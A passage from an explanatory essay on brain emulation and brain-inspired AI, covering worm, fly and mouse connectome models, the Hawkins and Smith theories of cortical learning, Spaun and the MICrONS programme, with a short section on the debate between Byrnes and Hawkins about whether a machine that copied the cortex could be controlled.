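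BAAIWorm is therefore partly a copy of the wiring and partly a model trained to match data. Training is a sensible way to fill the gaps, but, as with the simulations of cortex, different sets of connection strengths may fit the same recordings. A good fit is also only weak evidence that the model is accurate in situations nobody recorded. BAAIWorm has fewer than half of the worm's neurons and only one kind of behaviour, whereas a real worm can also learn to associate an odour with food.

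Another approach is to train an artificial neural network to predict the recordings without modeling the biology. Quilee Simeon and colleagues did this in 2024 with data from 284 worms, and their networks made good predictions for up to about 20 seconds. Predicting about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

Some of the difficulty is organizational, because the data come from many laboratories in different formats and no one group has all the necessary skills. In 2023 Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. By the end of 2025 they had not published a budget.

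### The fly

The fruit fly has about 400 times as many neurons as the worm, but in one respect it is easier to model, because many of its neurons fire spikes. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons from a map of an adult female's brain. Each is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, a single unit whose accumulated input gradually leaks away:

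d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*₀))/*T*,  d*g*/d*t* = −*g*/*τ*

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, *V*₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and *g* is the input from other neurons. The voltage moves towards *V*₀ + *g* over about *T* = 20 milliseconds, while the input fades over about *τ* = 5 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and returns to rest. Its spike then changes *g* in every neuron it connects to by an amount *w*:

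*w* = ± (number of synapses) × 0.275 millivolts

The number of synapses comes from the map. The sign is positive if the neuron excites others and negative if it inhibits them. The team inferred it from each neuron's transmitter, which software predicted from electron microscope images. The 0.275 was the only free parameter, and the other values came from earlier studies. These numbers imply that one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts, so a resting neuron fires only if spikes arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses at once, or repeatedly through fewer.

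No neuron in the model fires until the experimenter activates some. When the team activated the taste neurons that detect sugar, the signal spread through the brain to a motor neuron called MN9, which lifts the fly's proboscis to feed. The signal reached MN9 in every run. When the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it reached MN9 in only one run out of 100, so the result depends on the fly's real wiring.

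The team then tested the model on living flies. They used light to activate 106 types of neuron in the feeding area, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model had predicted that 11 types would move the proboscis, and 10 did. Of the other 95 types, which it had predicted would not, four did. The model was right for 95 per cent of the types, though predicting no movement every time would have been right for 87 per cent.

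Some more demanding tests involved a poorly understood group of taste neurons, which researchers had thought attracted flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from eating very sweet food. Both predictions proved correct.

The model also made a correct prediction about grooming. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate this neuron, although the map alone would suggest that both groups activate it, and recordings from real flies confirmed the prediction. In the model, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit the grooming neuron, which could explain its weaker effect, but nobody had yet tested this in a fly.

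Altogether, 91 per cent of 164 predictions agreed with experiments, or 84 per cent if the test of 106 types is excluded. This is strong evidence that wiring and transmitter types determine much of what happens in these circuits. But Shiu and colleagues chose feeding and grooming because they are reflexes with well-known inputs and outputs.

The model's neurons are silent at rest, so inhibiting one has no effect unless something else is exciting it. The model therefore missed a neuron that probably starts feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also made a wrong prediction about a neuron that appears to work through neuropeptides. The model does not include hunger or learning, and its builders did not expect its exact firing rates to be accurate.

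### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported Eon's claim to have connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body. In the company's video, a fly walks towards some food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, then walks on and eats.

Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study, is now head of engineering at Eon Systems. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) says the team combined existing parts: the 2024 brain model, another group's model of the fly's visual system, and NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program calculates how the brain responds to what the fly senses, then moves the body for the next 15 milliseconds.

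The brain model controls the body through only a few neurons. Activity in one sets the walking speed, activity in two others turns the fly, and MN9 makes it feed. The Eon Systems team chose by hand how strongly each of these neurons affects the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. The model's leg movements come from separate controllers trained to imitate walking flies. Eon Systems compares this to a driver who turns the wheel without controlling each explosion in the engine. It also calls the visual input "decorative", because that input so far has little effect on what the fly does.

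Two weeks after the announcement, Bing Brunton's group at the University of Washington made a simulated fly body walk by connecting it to a model of a worm's nervous system and training a neural network to translate between the two. This showed that walking is weak evidence that a model has copied a fly's brain. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus says that any random network connected to the body in this way might also produce a walking fly, and that Eon had not published enough detail to tell whether its model does better.

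The Transmitter says Eon trained its fly with reinforcement learning, while Eon's account mentions only imitation learning for the walking controllers. Either way, the objection holds for walking, because the leg movements come from the training. It is weaker for feeding and grooming, because the 2024 experiments showed that those responses come from the fly's wiring. Eon could answer the objection by shuffling the connections and checking whether the virtual fly still finds its food, cleans itself and eats.

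Shiu told The Transmitter that it was fair to say the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. It falls short of a minimal emulation as defined in the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, which Shiu co-wrote, because it has neither varied cell types nor synapses that change. By the 2008 milestones, it is a simulation of an organism but is far from an insect that remembers what it learned before the scan.

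Better maps should help with the link between brain and body. The map behind Eon's model covers the brain but not the nerve cord, which handles much of the control of the legs. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, October 2025) presents a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord. Modellers can use it to follow a command from the brain to the neurons that move a leg, instead of handing the command to a trained controller. They will still have to find out how those neurons and the leg muscles behave.

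### The mouse

Nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse brain. The largest piece mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre, or 0.2 per cent of the brain, and current projects aim to map about ten times that volume.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what it would take to map the rest. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* gives the main figures. Twenty electron microscopes would run continuously for about five years and produce about 500 petabytes of images, at a cost of $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron. The whole project would take up to 17 years.

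Maximilian Schons, who wrote the essay and also worked on the 2025 report, now sees a way to do it in about five years for $100 million. That is about $1.40 per neuron, a seventieth of the price for zebrafish. His plan depends on three recent advances. Expansion microscopy would replace the electron microscopes. Protein "barcodes" from the non-profit organization E11 Bio would give each neuron its own colour, so that software could match the pieces of a cell even where the trace is broken. Google's PATHFINDER, an AI tool for tracing neurons, would remove most of the proofreading.

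Each of these has worked on a small scale, but the estimate assumes they will work together on a whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that expansion methods have reached the necessary resolution in mouse cortex and other systems have imaged whole mouse brains quickly at a lower resolution. The barcodes were still a proof of concept.

Asimov Press gives PATHFINDER's proofreading speed as 67,200 cubic microns an hour. At that rate, proofreading a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres would take about 7.4 million hours. If those are hours of computer time, the job is easy, since 170 copies running day and night would finish in five years. If they are hours of human checking, wages of $13 an hour would use up the entire $100 million. The new estimate therefore looks more like a target than a price quote, though costs have already fallen far enough to make the Wellcome figures look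 too high.

A complete map would still not be enough to emulate a brain. Researchers can record from about a million neurons in a living mouse, or roughly 1 per cent of its brain, and physical limits may prevent them from ever recording every neuron. They would have to infer how the rest behave from their structure and chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues want to learn how to do this in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both structure and activity, and then apply the same rules to mice. The plan is reasonable but uncertain, because even after four decades with a map of the worm's wiring, nobody can reliably use it to predict how signals will travel.

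Modellers still have to estimate the human brain's wiring from scans, as the CerebroSim team did. A 2024 model from Fudan University in China used an MRI scan of one author's brain. Such a scan cannot show individual neurons or synapses, so the model could not have copied that person's memories or skills.

### Would emulation arrive in time to matter for AI?

Some people hope that emulation could make advanced AI safer, because a machine built like a human brain might share human values or at least be easier to understand. Schons took up the subject mainly for this reason but has become less certain about it because AI is developing so fast.

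Forecasts give good reason to doubt that brain emulation will arrive before other forms of general AI. Schons expects the first human emulation within "the next few decades", and Sandberg's model gives only a 2.4 per cent chance of one before 2040. But Legg favours a date before 2028 for a basic form of general AI, and AI researchers' median forecast even for machines that beat people at every task is 2047. Sandberg and Bostrom warned in 2008 that AI might overtake emulation.

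Supporters can reply that hardly anyone has tried. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a large investment could change its prospects. But Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that money can easily buy more microscopes and computers, while it does less to fill gaps in neuroscience. Those gaps now seem to be the main obstacle, since researchers have had a map of the worm's wiring for 40 years and can easily afford the computers to run it.

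Advanced AI might close the gaps. AI already does most of the tracing, and a much more capable system could design experiments and work out how neurons behave from the results. But emulation would then be a product of advanced AI instead of an alternative to it. Preserving, expanding, staining and photographing the tissue would still take time. If the cost scales with the number of neurons, mapping a human brain at Schons's price for a mouse would cost about $120 billion. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that later found it had failed to label an important protein would have to start again with another brain. The team would probably also want to test the method on mice first, and to watch an emulated mouse long enough to see whether it learns normally.

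Emulation is therefore unlikely to come before advanced AI unless AI development slows greatly or stops for many years. If it does come, it could come suddenly, after decades of seeming to make no progress. In about a third of Sandberg's scenarios, neuroscience is the last of the three requirements to arrive. Computers could by then be far more powerful than one emulation needs, so the first success might quickly lead to many copies, or to copies that run much faster than a human brain.

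## Can the cortex's method of learning be found and rebuilt?

Nobody has yet found the cortex's method of learning. The entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins and the computer architect James E. Smith have made the two most developed attempts. Their programs learn quickly from little data, but only on small tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits or household objects.

A learning method can be much simpler than what it learns, so an engineer who knew the cortex's method could skip the measurements that have held up plans to copy a brain's wiring. But this works only if the cortex has a general learning rule to find.

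### The case for a uniform cortex

The idea that all parts of the neocortex work the same way comes from Vernon Mountcastle, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University. In 1957 he reported that neurons stacked above one another in a cat's cortex respond to the same kind of touch on the same patch of skin. In 1978 he proposed that the whole neocortex consists of such columns, that they all perform the same basic operation, and that one area handles vision and another hearing only because they receive different inputs.

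Subutai Ahmad of Hawkins's company, Numenta, defends this view in *Will machines ever be intelligent?*, a podcast with Burger and Fusi. He estimates that the human neocortex has roughly 100,000 columns of perhaps 50,000 neurons each, with essentially the same internal circuit in the areas for vision, language and movement. A mouse's columns are smaller but very similar. Ahmad argues that evolution made mammals more intelligent mostly by adding columns, which would explain how the human cortex could grow so quickly.

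The best experimental evidence comes from ferrets. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT operated on newborn animals so that fibres from the eye grew into the pathway that normally carries sound. Cells in the auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in visual cortex do. In 2000 the group reported that the ferrets behaved as if they saw lights shown to the rewired half of the brain. In people blind from an early age, visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille.

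Other evidence counts against a single repeated circuit. Since the early 1900s, anatomists have divided the cortex into dozens of areas based on differences they can see under a microscope. The motor cortex has hardly any of the layer that receives most sensory input elsewhere, and primary visual cortex in monkeys and humans is unusually dense. The rewired ferrets' map of angles was less orderly than the one in normal visual cortex, and their vision was blurrier. In 2005 Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams of the University of California, San Francisco, pointed out that one well-known kind of column is present in some squirrel monkeys and absent in others, with no obvious effect on their sight.

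Researchers don't even agree on what a column is. James Albus, in *Reverse Engineering the Brain* (2008), describes columns half a millimetre across in a cortex of 2,000 square centimetres. That makes about a million columns, ten times Ahmad's number.

The ferret experiments show that a patch of young cortex can learn to handle a kind of input it did not evolve for. This is good evidence for a flexible method of learning, but much weaker evidence that every patch has the same circuit. Even if every patch did have the same circuit, that would not tell us what the circuit does, just as identical logic gates can run any program. AI has since given the premise some indirect support. Engineers now train one type of artificial neural network, the transformer, on text, images and sound, so a single method can evidently serve many kinds of data, though engineers did not find this one by studying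 cortical columns.

### Hawkins's plan

Hawkins began a PhD in neuroscience at Berkeley in 1986, hoping to learn how intelligence works, and was told that nobody there could help with so large a project. He left, founded Palm Computing and made the PalmPilot, a forerunner of the smartphone. In 2004 he set out his theory in *On Intelligence*, written with the journalist Sandra Blakeslee, and the next year he co-founded Numenta to turn the theory into software.

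The book describes the cortex as a memory that constantly predicts what it will sense next. Doug Burger of Microsoft Research remembers an example from it in which someone raises a basement step that has always been a few inches too low, forgets about the change, and nearly falls the next time down. By the third or fourth trip, the new step feels normal. The person's brain had a precise expectation of the step's height, which the person was not aware of, and a few errors were enough to correct it.

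Hawkins wanted to extract this method without copying the rest of the brain. "I'm not into brain emulation at all," he says in MIT Technology Review's *We'll never have true AI without first understanding the brain* (2021). His forecasts have varied. Ciencia en Canoa's *Inside a big bet on future machine intelligence* (2014) described Numenta as on the verge of a breakthrough. In 2019 he expected brain-like general AI within about 20 years, and in 2021 he thought machines would be able to build a habitat on Mars unaided by the end of the century.

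### How hierarchical temporal memory works

Numenta called its method hierarchical temporal memory, or HTM. The version it used from about 2010 is a network of simplified neurons that learns sequences. In an interview quoted in Man Without Qualities' *How to Build a Digital Brain* (2013), Hawkins said the company's product ran about 60,000 of these neurons, a millionth of a human brain. He also said he was "very confident" that this sequence memory was the core of all intelligence.

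The usual network has 2,048 minicolumns (thin columns, much smaller than Mountcastle's) with 32 cells in each, or 65,536 cells. It repeats four steps:

1. The software converts an input, such as a temperature reading, into a string of bits. The 40 minicolumns whose connections match it best become active, about 2 per cent of the total.
2. In each active minicolumn, any cell that had predicted this input fires and silences its neighbours. If no cell had predicted it, all 32 fire.
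3. The firing cells send signals to other cells. A cell that receives enough of them on one branch gets ready to fire at the next step. This is the network's prediction.
4. The next input arrives, and the network strengthens the synapses that led to correct predictions.

Keeping so few minicolumns active makes patterns hard to confuse. Suppose a branch has synapses from 20 of the 40 active cells in a pattern, and responds when at least 10 of the 20 are firing. It will still respond to the pattern if half of those 20 cells are silent, but a random set of 40 cells out of 2,048 will trigger it less than once in a trillion tries. The network can therefore make several predictions at once without mixing them up.

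The 32 cells in a minicolumn let the network represent context. Suppose it has learned two sequences, A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y. The letter B always activates the same 40 minicolumns, but a different cell fires in each one depending on whether A or X came first. Those cells lead to different cells for C, which predict D in one case and Y in the other. One cell out of 32 in each of 40 minicolumns gives 32⁴⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible codes for the same letter. If B arrives with nothing before it, all the cells in its minicolumns fire, and after C the network predicts both D and Y. *Jeff's new article in IEEE Spectrum*, a discussion on Numenta's forum, compares this to hearing a melody, where a few notes are usually enough to identify the tune.

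Learning consists of making and breaking connections. Every potential synapse has a "permanence" between 0 and 1, and it carries signals only above a threshold, typically 0.5. All working synapses are equally strong. When a cell predicts correctly, the permanence of the synapses that contributed rises by, say, 0.1, and that of the others on the same branch falls a little. A synapse at 0.45 would start working after a single success, and one that stops being useful will eventually disconnect. Ahmad cites a study of adult mice in which about 30 per cent of the synapses in one part of the brain disappeared every four days and new ones replaced them. Most of those synapses were weak. He suspects that the brain constantly forms connections speculatively and keeps the few that prove useful.

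Despite the name, this sequence memory has only one layer of cells and no hierarchy.

Numenta tested HTM mainly on streams of measurements. In 2015 the company published a benchmark in which programs must flag unusual events in data such as server loads as the data arrives. HTM scored about 70 out of 100, among the best results, and a detector from Twitter scored about 47. The next year Numenta's researchers used HTM to predict taxi demand in New York. It did about as well as a standard recurrent neural network and adapted faster when they altered the pattern of demand.

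These are respectable results on a narrow kind of problem. Numenta designed the anomaly test itself, and in 2020 the computer scientists Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh criticized several popular anomaly-detection benchmarks, including Numenta's, for doubtful labels and overly easy problems. HTM never competed seriously with deep learning on images, speech or language, where AI was making most of its progress.

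### A thousand brains

HTM could learn a melody but had no way to represent the shape of a coffee cup. To address this, Hawkins began developing the Thousand Brains theory in about 2016. In this theory, every column learns complete models of objects by tracking where its sensor is on the object. A column that gets signals from one fingertip learns that moving up the side of the cup leads to a rim. Thousands of columns, each with its own partial view, then vote on what the object is.

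The first software based on the theory is called Monty, after Mountcastle. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by Hawkins, explains how it recognizes objects. A "learning module", the software's equivalent of a column, stores each object as a set of points in space, with the angle of the surface and features such as colour at each point. To identify an object, the module keeps a list of hypotheses, each consisting of an object *m*, a rotation *R*, a location *x* on the object, and a score *e* for the evidence so far.

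If the sensor then moves by *v*, the module updates the location in every hypothesis:

*x* → *x* + *R*⁻¹*v*

The *R*⁻¹ adjusts the movement in case the object is turned. If a mug is lying on its side, for example, moving the sensor sideways takes it along the mug from base to rim. The module compares what it senses with what each hypothesis predicts at the new location. A hypothesis's score rises or falls depending on whether the surface is at the predicted angle. A matching colour can also raise the score, but a mismatch cannot lower it, because mugs come in different colours. The module stops when one hypothesis is far enough ahead, or when the only ones left are rotations it cannot tell apart, which is how it detects that an object such as a bowl is symmetrical.

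Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on a standard set of household objects. They report that it recognized objects from angles it had never seen, that its modules reached an answer faster when they voted, and that it avoided a persistent problem in deep learning by learning new objects without overwriting old ones. But Monty had considerable help, because its camera measured depth as well as colour, and during training the researchers told it which object it was looking at and how the object was turned. They call the system "nascent" and say its methods are closest to those robots already use to locate themselves in a building.

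Monty also has no simulated neurons. It stores points in ordinary three-dimensional coordinates, and Leadholm and colleagues write that they are not aiming for biological realism. In Marr's terms, Hawkins's group started with both the brain's algorithm and part of its physical machinery, but has kept only a theory of the algorithm.

Numenta turned the work into an independent non-profit, the Thousand Brains Project, in January 2025. That year the team experimented with robots and an ultrasound probe. In *2026/04* (2026), a review of the first quarter on the project's forum, vclay reported that the programmers had since made 197 sets of changes to the code, built a prototype link to a physics simulator, and improved how Monty represents objects made of other objects. This is reasonable progress for a small research team, but Monty is still a long way from general intelligence.

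### What happened to the three essential features

In June 2017 Hawkins wrote in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that machines would not become truly intelligent without three features of the brain: learning by rewiring, sparse representations and embodiment. The transformer was introduced the same month, so the claim has since been fairly tested.

Hawkins used "learning by rewiring" to mean learning that is fast, never stops, and adds to old knowledge without damaging it. Large language models don't learn this way. Their set of connections is fixed from the start, and developers normally freeze the strengths of those connections after training. A model can use new information in a conversation, but the conversation does not change its connections.

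Only some leading models are sparse. Llama 3.1 uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every fragment of text, while DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion. Its designers made it sparse to save computing. It switches whole blocks of the network on and off, whereas sparsity in the brain extends down to single cells.

Embodiment is harder to judge, because Hawkins defines it loosely. In 2021 he said that an AI could do without a physical body and "move" around the internet. AI systems that browse websites and run programs might qualify as embodied. But before they acted, the models behind them had learned language, and a great deal about the world, from text that people had written.

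As a forecast of what machines could do without these features, the claim was wrong. Language models can write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation that passes for human, and most of them learned to do so without rewiring or a body. But Hawkins told MIT Technology Review that AI was great and useful but "I just don't think it's intelligent", and that tests of performance such as Turing's miss the point. After ChatGPT appeared, he called it one of the "more limited forms of AI" and predicted that truly intelligent machines would work like the brain, in a passage copied into the forum thread *Seeking a Jeff Hawkins quote*.

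If intelligence means working as the brain does, the 2017 claim is true by definition and no machine could refute it. Leadholm and colleagues give a more interesting reply by naming differences that can be measured. They say that current AI needs orders of magnitude more language than any child hears, and that it tends to forget old tasks when it learns new ones. Those differences are real, and a system without them would be valuable. But they suggest that brains learn more efficiently, which is a weaker claim than Hawkins's that machines could not become intelligent any other way. In an essay quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's *For truly intelligent AI, we need to mimic the brain's sensorimotor principles*, he predicts that brain-based methods will "replace deep learning as the central technology". So far Numenta has made more use of sparsity, which it uses to run conventional neural networks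 faster, by up to 50 times according to Hawkins.

Hawkins was right about the importance of prediction, the central idea of his 2004 book. Language models learn by predicting the next fragment of text and correcting their errors. tianpan.co's *On Intelligence, Chapter by Chapter* (2026), an engineer's rereading, concludes that Hawkins was right about what the brain does and almost certainly wrong about how to build a machine that does it. But engineers didn't need his book to get the idea. Around 1950, Claude Shannon was already measuring how well people predict the next letter of a text.

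### Smith's roadmap

Smith came to the problem from computer design, where he had helped develop the methods processors use to predict which instructions they will need next. After retiring from the University of Wisconsin, he spent years working on neurons at his home in Montana. He presented "A Roadmap for Reverse-Architecting the Brain's Neocortex" at a computing conference in Phoenix in June 2019.

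Computer engineers cope with complexity by working in layers, each of which hides the details of the one below. Smith proposed to find similar layers in the cortex and work upwards. The first step, according to the abstract of his talk, is to get from the electrical behaviour of cells to simple mathematical operations. He thought neuroscience already provided a firm foundation for this. The second is to combine those operations into useful building blocks, for which he found much less experimental evidence. The first milestone is a network that learns continually, without labelled examples and on little energy. He left higher mental functions for "decades to come" and gave no dates.

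According to Communications of the ACM, Smith told the students in the audience that they could catch up in a few months with a good desktop computer, because so little had been done.

His design rests on three ideas from neuroscience. Neurons pass on information through the timing of single spikes, and a strongly stimulated neuron fires earlier. Inhibitory cells act on a whole group of neurons at once, so the first neuron to fire silences the rest. Each synapse changes according to whether its input arrived before or after the neuron fired. Smith called this last rule, known as spike-timing-dependent plasticity, "where the magic is".

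*A Temporal Neural Network Architecture for Online Learning* (Smith, 2020) describes a model neuron in which a spike arriving at a synapse of weight *w* produces a response that rises by one unit per time step until it reaches *w*, and then stays there. The neuron adds up the responses from all its synapses and fires when the total reaches a threshold.

Suppose that two neurons, P and Q, share four input lines and have a threshold of 7. Lines 1 and 2 carry a spike at time 0, line 3 carries one at time 1, and line 4 is silent. The totals are:

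| Neuron | Weights on lines 1 to 4 | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7, fires | |
| Q | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7, too late |
| P after learning | 3, 3, 4, 0 | 2 | 5 | 8, fires | | |

P fires first and silences Q, so the pair classifies the input as belonging to P's category. The weights of lines 1, 2 and 3 then go up because those lines delivered spikes before P fired, and the weight of line 4 goes down because it delivered none. (Each weight changes by a full unit here, but Smith mostly uses smaller steps.) The next time the same pattern arrives, P fires at time 2. P learned the pattern without a label, and each synapse used only information available at that synapse, whereas backpropagation has to send errors back through the whole network.

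Smith tested a network of three such layers, with about 3 million synapses, on 70,000 images of handwritten digits, showing each image once. A simple final stage, which did receive the correct answers, learned to match the categories to digits. The error rate fell well below 10 per cent within 4,000 images. In his comparison, other methods that learn from a continuous stream needed about 100 times as many examples to do as well. Partway through, he also flipped all the images, and later he swapped the labels of odd and even digits. The network recovered each time within about 3,000 to 12,000 images.

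That is fast learning, and it meets much of the first milestone on a small scale. But recovering from swapped labels means replacing old knowledge, which is easier than adding new knowledge while keeping the old. Recognising digits is also an easy test, and conventional networks were more than 99 per cent accurate at it by the late 1990s.

Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University have continued the work. In *NeuroAI Temporal Neural Networks (NeuTNNs)*, Venkatachalam, Vellaisamy and colleagues (2026) gave the neurons several branches, each recognizing its own pattern, much like the cells in HTM. A single layer of these neurons reached 95 per cent accuracy on the digits, compared with about 94 per cent for Smith's multilayer network, and nearly 96 per cent after the team removed almost half the synapses. The team has also adopted Hawkins's reference frames and designed a circuit that can learn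 the layout of 40 small simulated environments. The designs exist as chip layouts and use very little power. After seven years, however, the published results still mostly concern digits, simple sensor signals and small maps, and the higher functions on Smith's roadmap remain far off.

### Albus, Spaun and the Whole Brain Architecture

Other researchers doubted that a method of learning would be enough and tried to work out how the parts of a brain fit together.

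Albus, a roboticist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, suggested that each column works with the thalamus, a relay station beneath the cortex, as a small computer that holds a record of some object or event, with its properties, its current state and pointers to related records. One kind of nerve fibre would carry the data and another the addresses. Pointers could explain why the world seems to stay still when the eyes move, because the brain would only have to change where an image points, not move the image. Albus thought engineers might reverse-engineer the brain at this level with the next generation of parallel computers. Those computers arrived, but his proposal was a set of hypotheses. The cortex does send many fibres back to the thalamus, but this is not evidence that they carry addresses.

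Spaun, a brain model that Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo published in 2012, has 2.5 million spiking neurons and performs eight tasks, including copying the handwriting style of a digit, remembering a list, counting, answering questions about a list and completing a pattern. An experimenter shows it a code such as "A3" to indicate the next task, and it draws its answers. A model of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help choose actions, directs information between the other parts, so the same memory can serve several tasks.

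Eliasmith reports that Spaun makes the same kinds of mistakes as people when it recalls a list, takes as long as people do for each step when it counts silently, and completes patterns about as well as a person of average intelligence. None of the simulations of brain tissue has done anything comparable, though several are far larger. But Spaun's builders worked out most of its connections in advance to perform the functions they wanted. It can learn which of several actions brings a reward, but very little else. Spaun is therefore good evidence that spiking neurons arranged like a brain can do varied mental work, but it doesn't show how a brain acquires that ability.

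Hodžić, in *Computational model discovers new types of neurons hidden in decade-old dataset*, describes a more recent model that learned its task, which was to sort patterns of dots into two groups. Researchers at Dartmouth and MIT built it by connecting simulated neurons the way the cortex connects to the striatum, part of the basal ganglia. Some of the model's neurons kept predicting the wrong group, and did so more strongly as the model improved. The researchers then went back to recordings of monkeys doing the same task and found such neurons there too. The result is impressive for neuroscience, although sorting dots is easy for conventional AI.

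Japan's Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit founded in 2015, has the most explicit plan for a complete system. Its founders reason that each part of the brain does something a machine-learning program could do, so engineers can write a program for each part and connect the programs as the brain connects its parts. They aimed to build general AI by about 2030. Much of their work has gone into describing what each region does in a form programmers can use, and they have not announced a complete system. Three or four years remain, but combining the programs is the hard part, because programs that work separately may not learn well together.

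### Byrnes's warning

Investors still think the cortex's method is worth looking for. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) says that Flourish, founded in 2025, will study cortical columns in its own laboratory to build AI that uses much less power. The company reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks this kind of research could succeed and worries that it will. He argues, much as Mountcastle did, that a genome is far too small to specify everything an adult knows, so most of the cortex must start out nearly blank and learn by some fairly compact method, which people can eventually discover. Byrnes has written that if researchers had a complete simulator of the neocortex, they could turn it into a system with superhuman reasoning across many subjects within years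 rather than decades.

Byrnes expects that people who rebuilt the cortex's method of learning would have only sketchy and unreliable ways to make the system do what they want, and that it would become more dangerous as they enlarged and tuned it. Having a working system to study would help less than they might hope, because the control methods that are easiest to find work for a while and then suddenly fail. He has therefore declined to help reverse-engineer the neocortex until there is a better plan for what happens if it works, and he avoids publishing his detailed guesses about what its layers compute. He instead studies the older parts of the brain, which he thinks produce the reward signals that shape what people want.

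Hawkins is much less worried. His view is the title of Sima's interview with him, *'AI will not destroy humanity'*. He argues that the neocortex builds a model of the world, while fear, ambition and the wish to survive come from older parts of the brain. A machine that copied only the neocortex would therefore have none of these unless somebody added them.

Byrnes agrees with Hawkins about where the drives come from, so they disagree mostly about what engineers would do next. Hawkins's argument is reassuring only if engineers leave out any source of motivation, but a machine without one is not much use. Even Monty's modules set goals, although these are only places to look next, and companies that sell AI want systems that can pursue a customer's aims for hours. Those companies would have to give a machine cortex some source of motivation, and Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to design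 one that reliably leads to the intended goals.

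## Do maps and recordings of cortex reveal how it computes?

Maps and recordings have revealed some rules about which neurons in the cortex connect, but no method of computing or learning that engineers have adopted. The largest attempt to find one was MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), a five-year, $100 million programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA launched in 2016. Hawkins and Smith had based their theories mostly on neuroscientists' published findings. The MICrONS teams set out to collect much better evidence by recording activity in a piece of cortex and then mapping that piece's wiring.

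### The plan for MICrONS

Jacob Vogelstein, who conceived the programme, said in Quanta Magazine's *Mapping the Brain to Build Better Machines* that he wanted to "revolutionize machine learning". At the time, software needed thousands of labelled pictures to learn what a dog looks like. David Cox, a neuroscientist at Harvard, told MIT Technology Review that his daughter had needed to see only one dog.

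The researchers suspected that feedback might explain the difference. In most artificial networks of the time, signals ran only from input to output, whereas the cortex has at least as many fibres running back as forward. Tai Sing Lee of Carnegie Mellon University said that in one part of the visual cortex only 5 to 10 per cent of the synapses carry input from the eyes.

The three participating teams all started from an old theory called analysis by synthesis, in which the brain predicts what it is about to see and then corrects the prediction. Cox's team at Harvard thought the brain does this with something like the physics engine of a video game. Lee and the Harvard geneticist George Church thought the brain keeps a library of parts and learns how they fit together, for example that leaves tend to appear on branches. Andreas Tolias's team at Baylor College of Medicine, with partners at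 the Allen Institute and Princeton, thought the brain forms statistical expectations from experience, and planned to test several versions of the idea.

The programme also planned to test each team's software. By the summer of 2017, the algorithm was to find more examples of an unfamiliar object among thousands of unlabelled images after being shown one. The full maps were not due until the end of the five-year programme, so the early algorithms had to rely mostly on existing theory. *Teasing Out the Mysteries of the Brain to Enhance Artificial Intelligence* (Chiu, 2018) reported that IARPA was funding only two teams by February 2018.

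### One mouse and half a billion synapses

The main results appeared in April 2025. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) described a 1.3 by 0.87 by 0.82 millimetre block of tissue from a single mouse.

At Baylor, the mouse stood on a treadmill with its head held still and watched videos in 14 sessions of about 84 minutes each, over about a week. Most of the material was ten-second clips of films, sports and virtual scenes, and the rest was artificial patterns. The mouse carried a gene that made its excitatory neurons glow when active, so the team could record from about 76,000 of them.

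The Allen Institute then cut the tissue into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. The cutting took 12 days, and people watched the machine around the clock in case it lost several slices in a row. Five electron microscopes photographed the slices for six months and produced two petabytes of images. At Princeton, software traced the cells, and people corrected a subset of them by hand. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells, including non-neuronal cells, and about half a billion synapses. That is at least thirty times the 3 to 15 million synapses that Quanta had given as the expected number in 2016.

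In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that it was useless to ask for things like the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. MICrONS came close to providing this, but its recordings leave out the inhibitory neurons and the deepest layer of the cortex, and they track calcium, not individual spikes.

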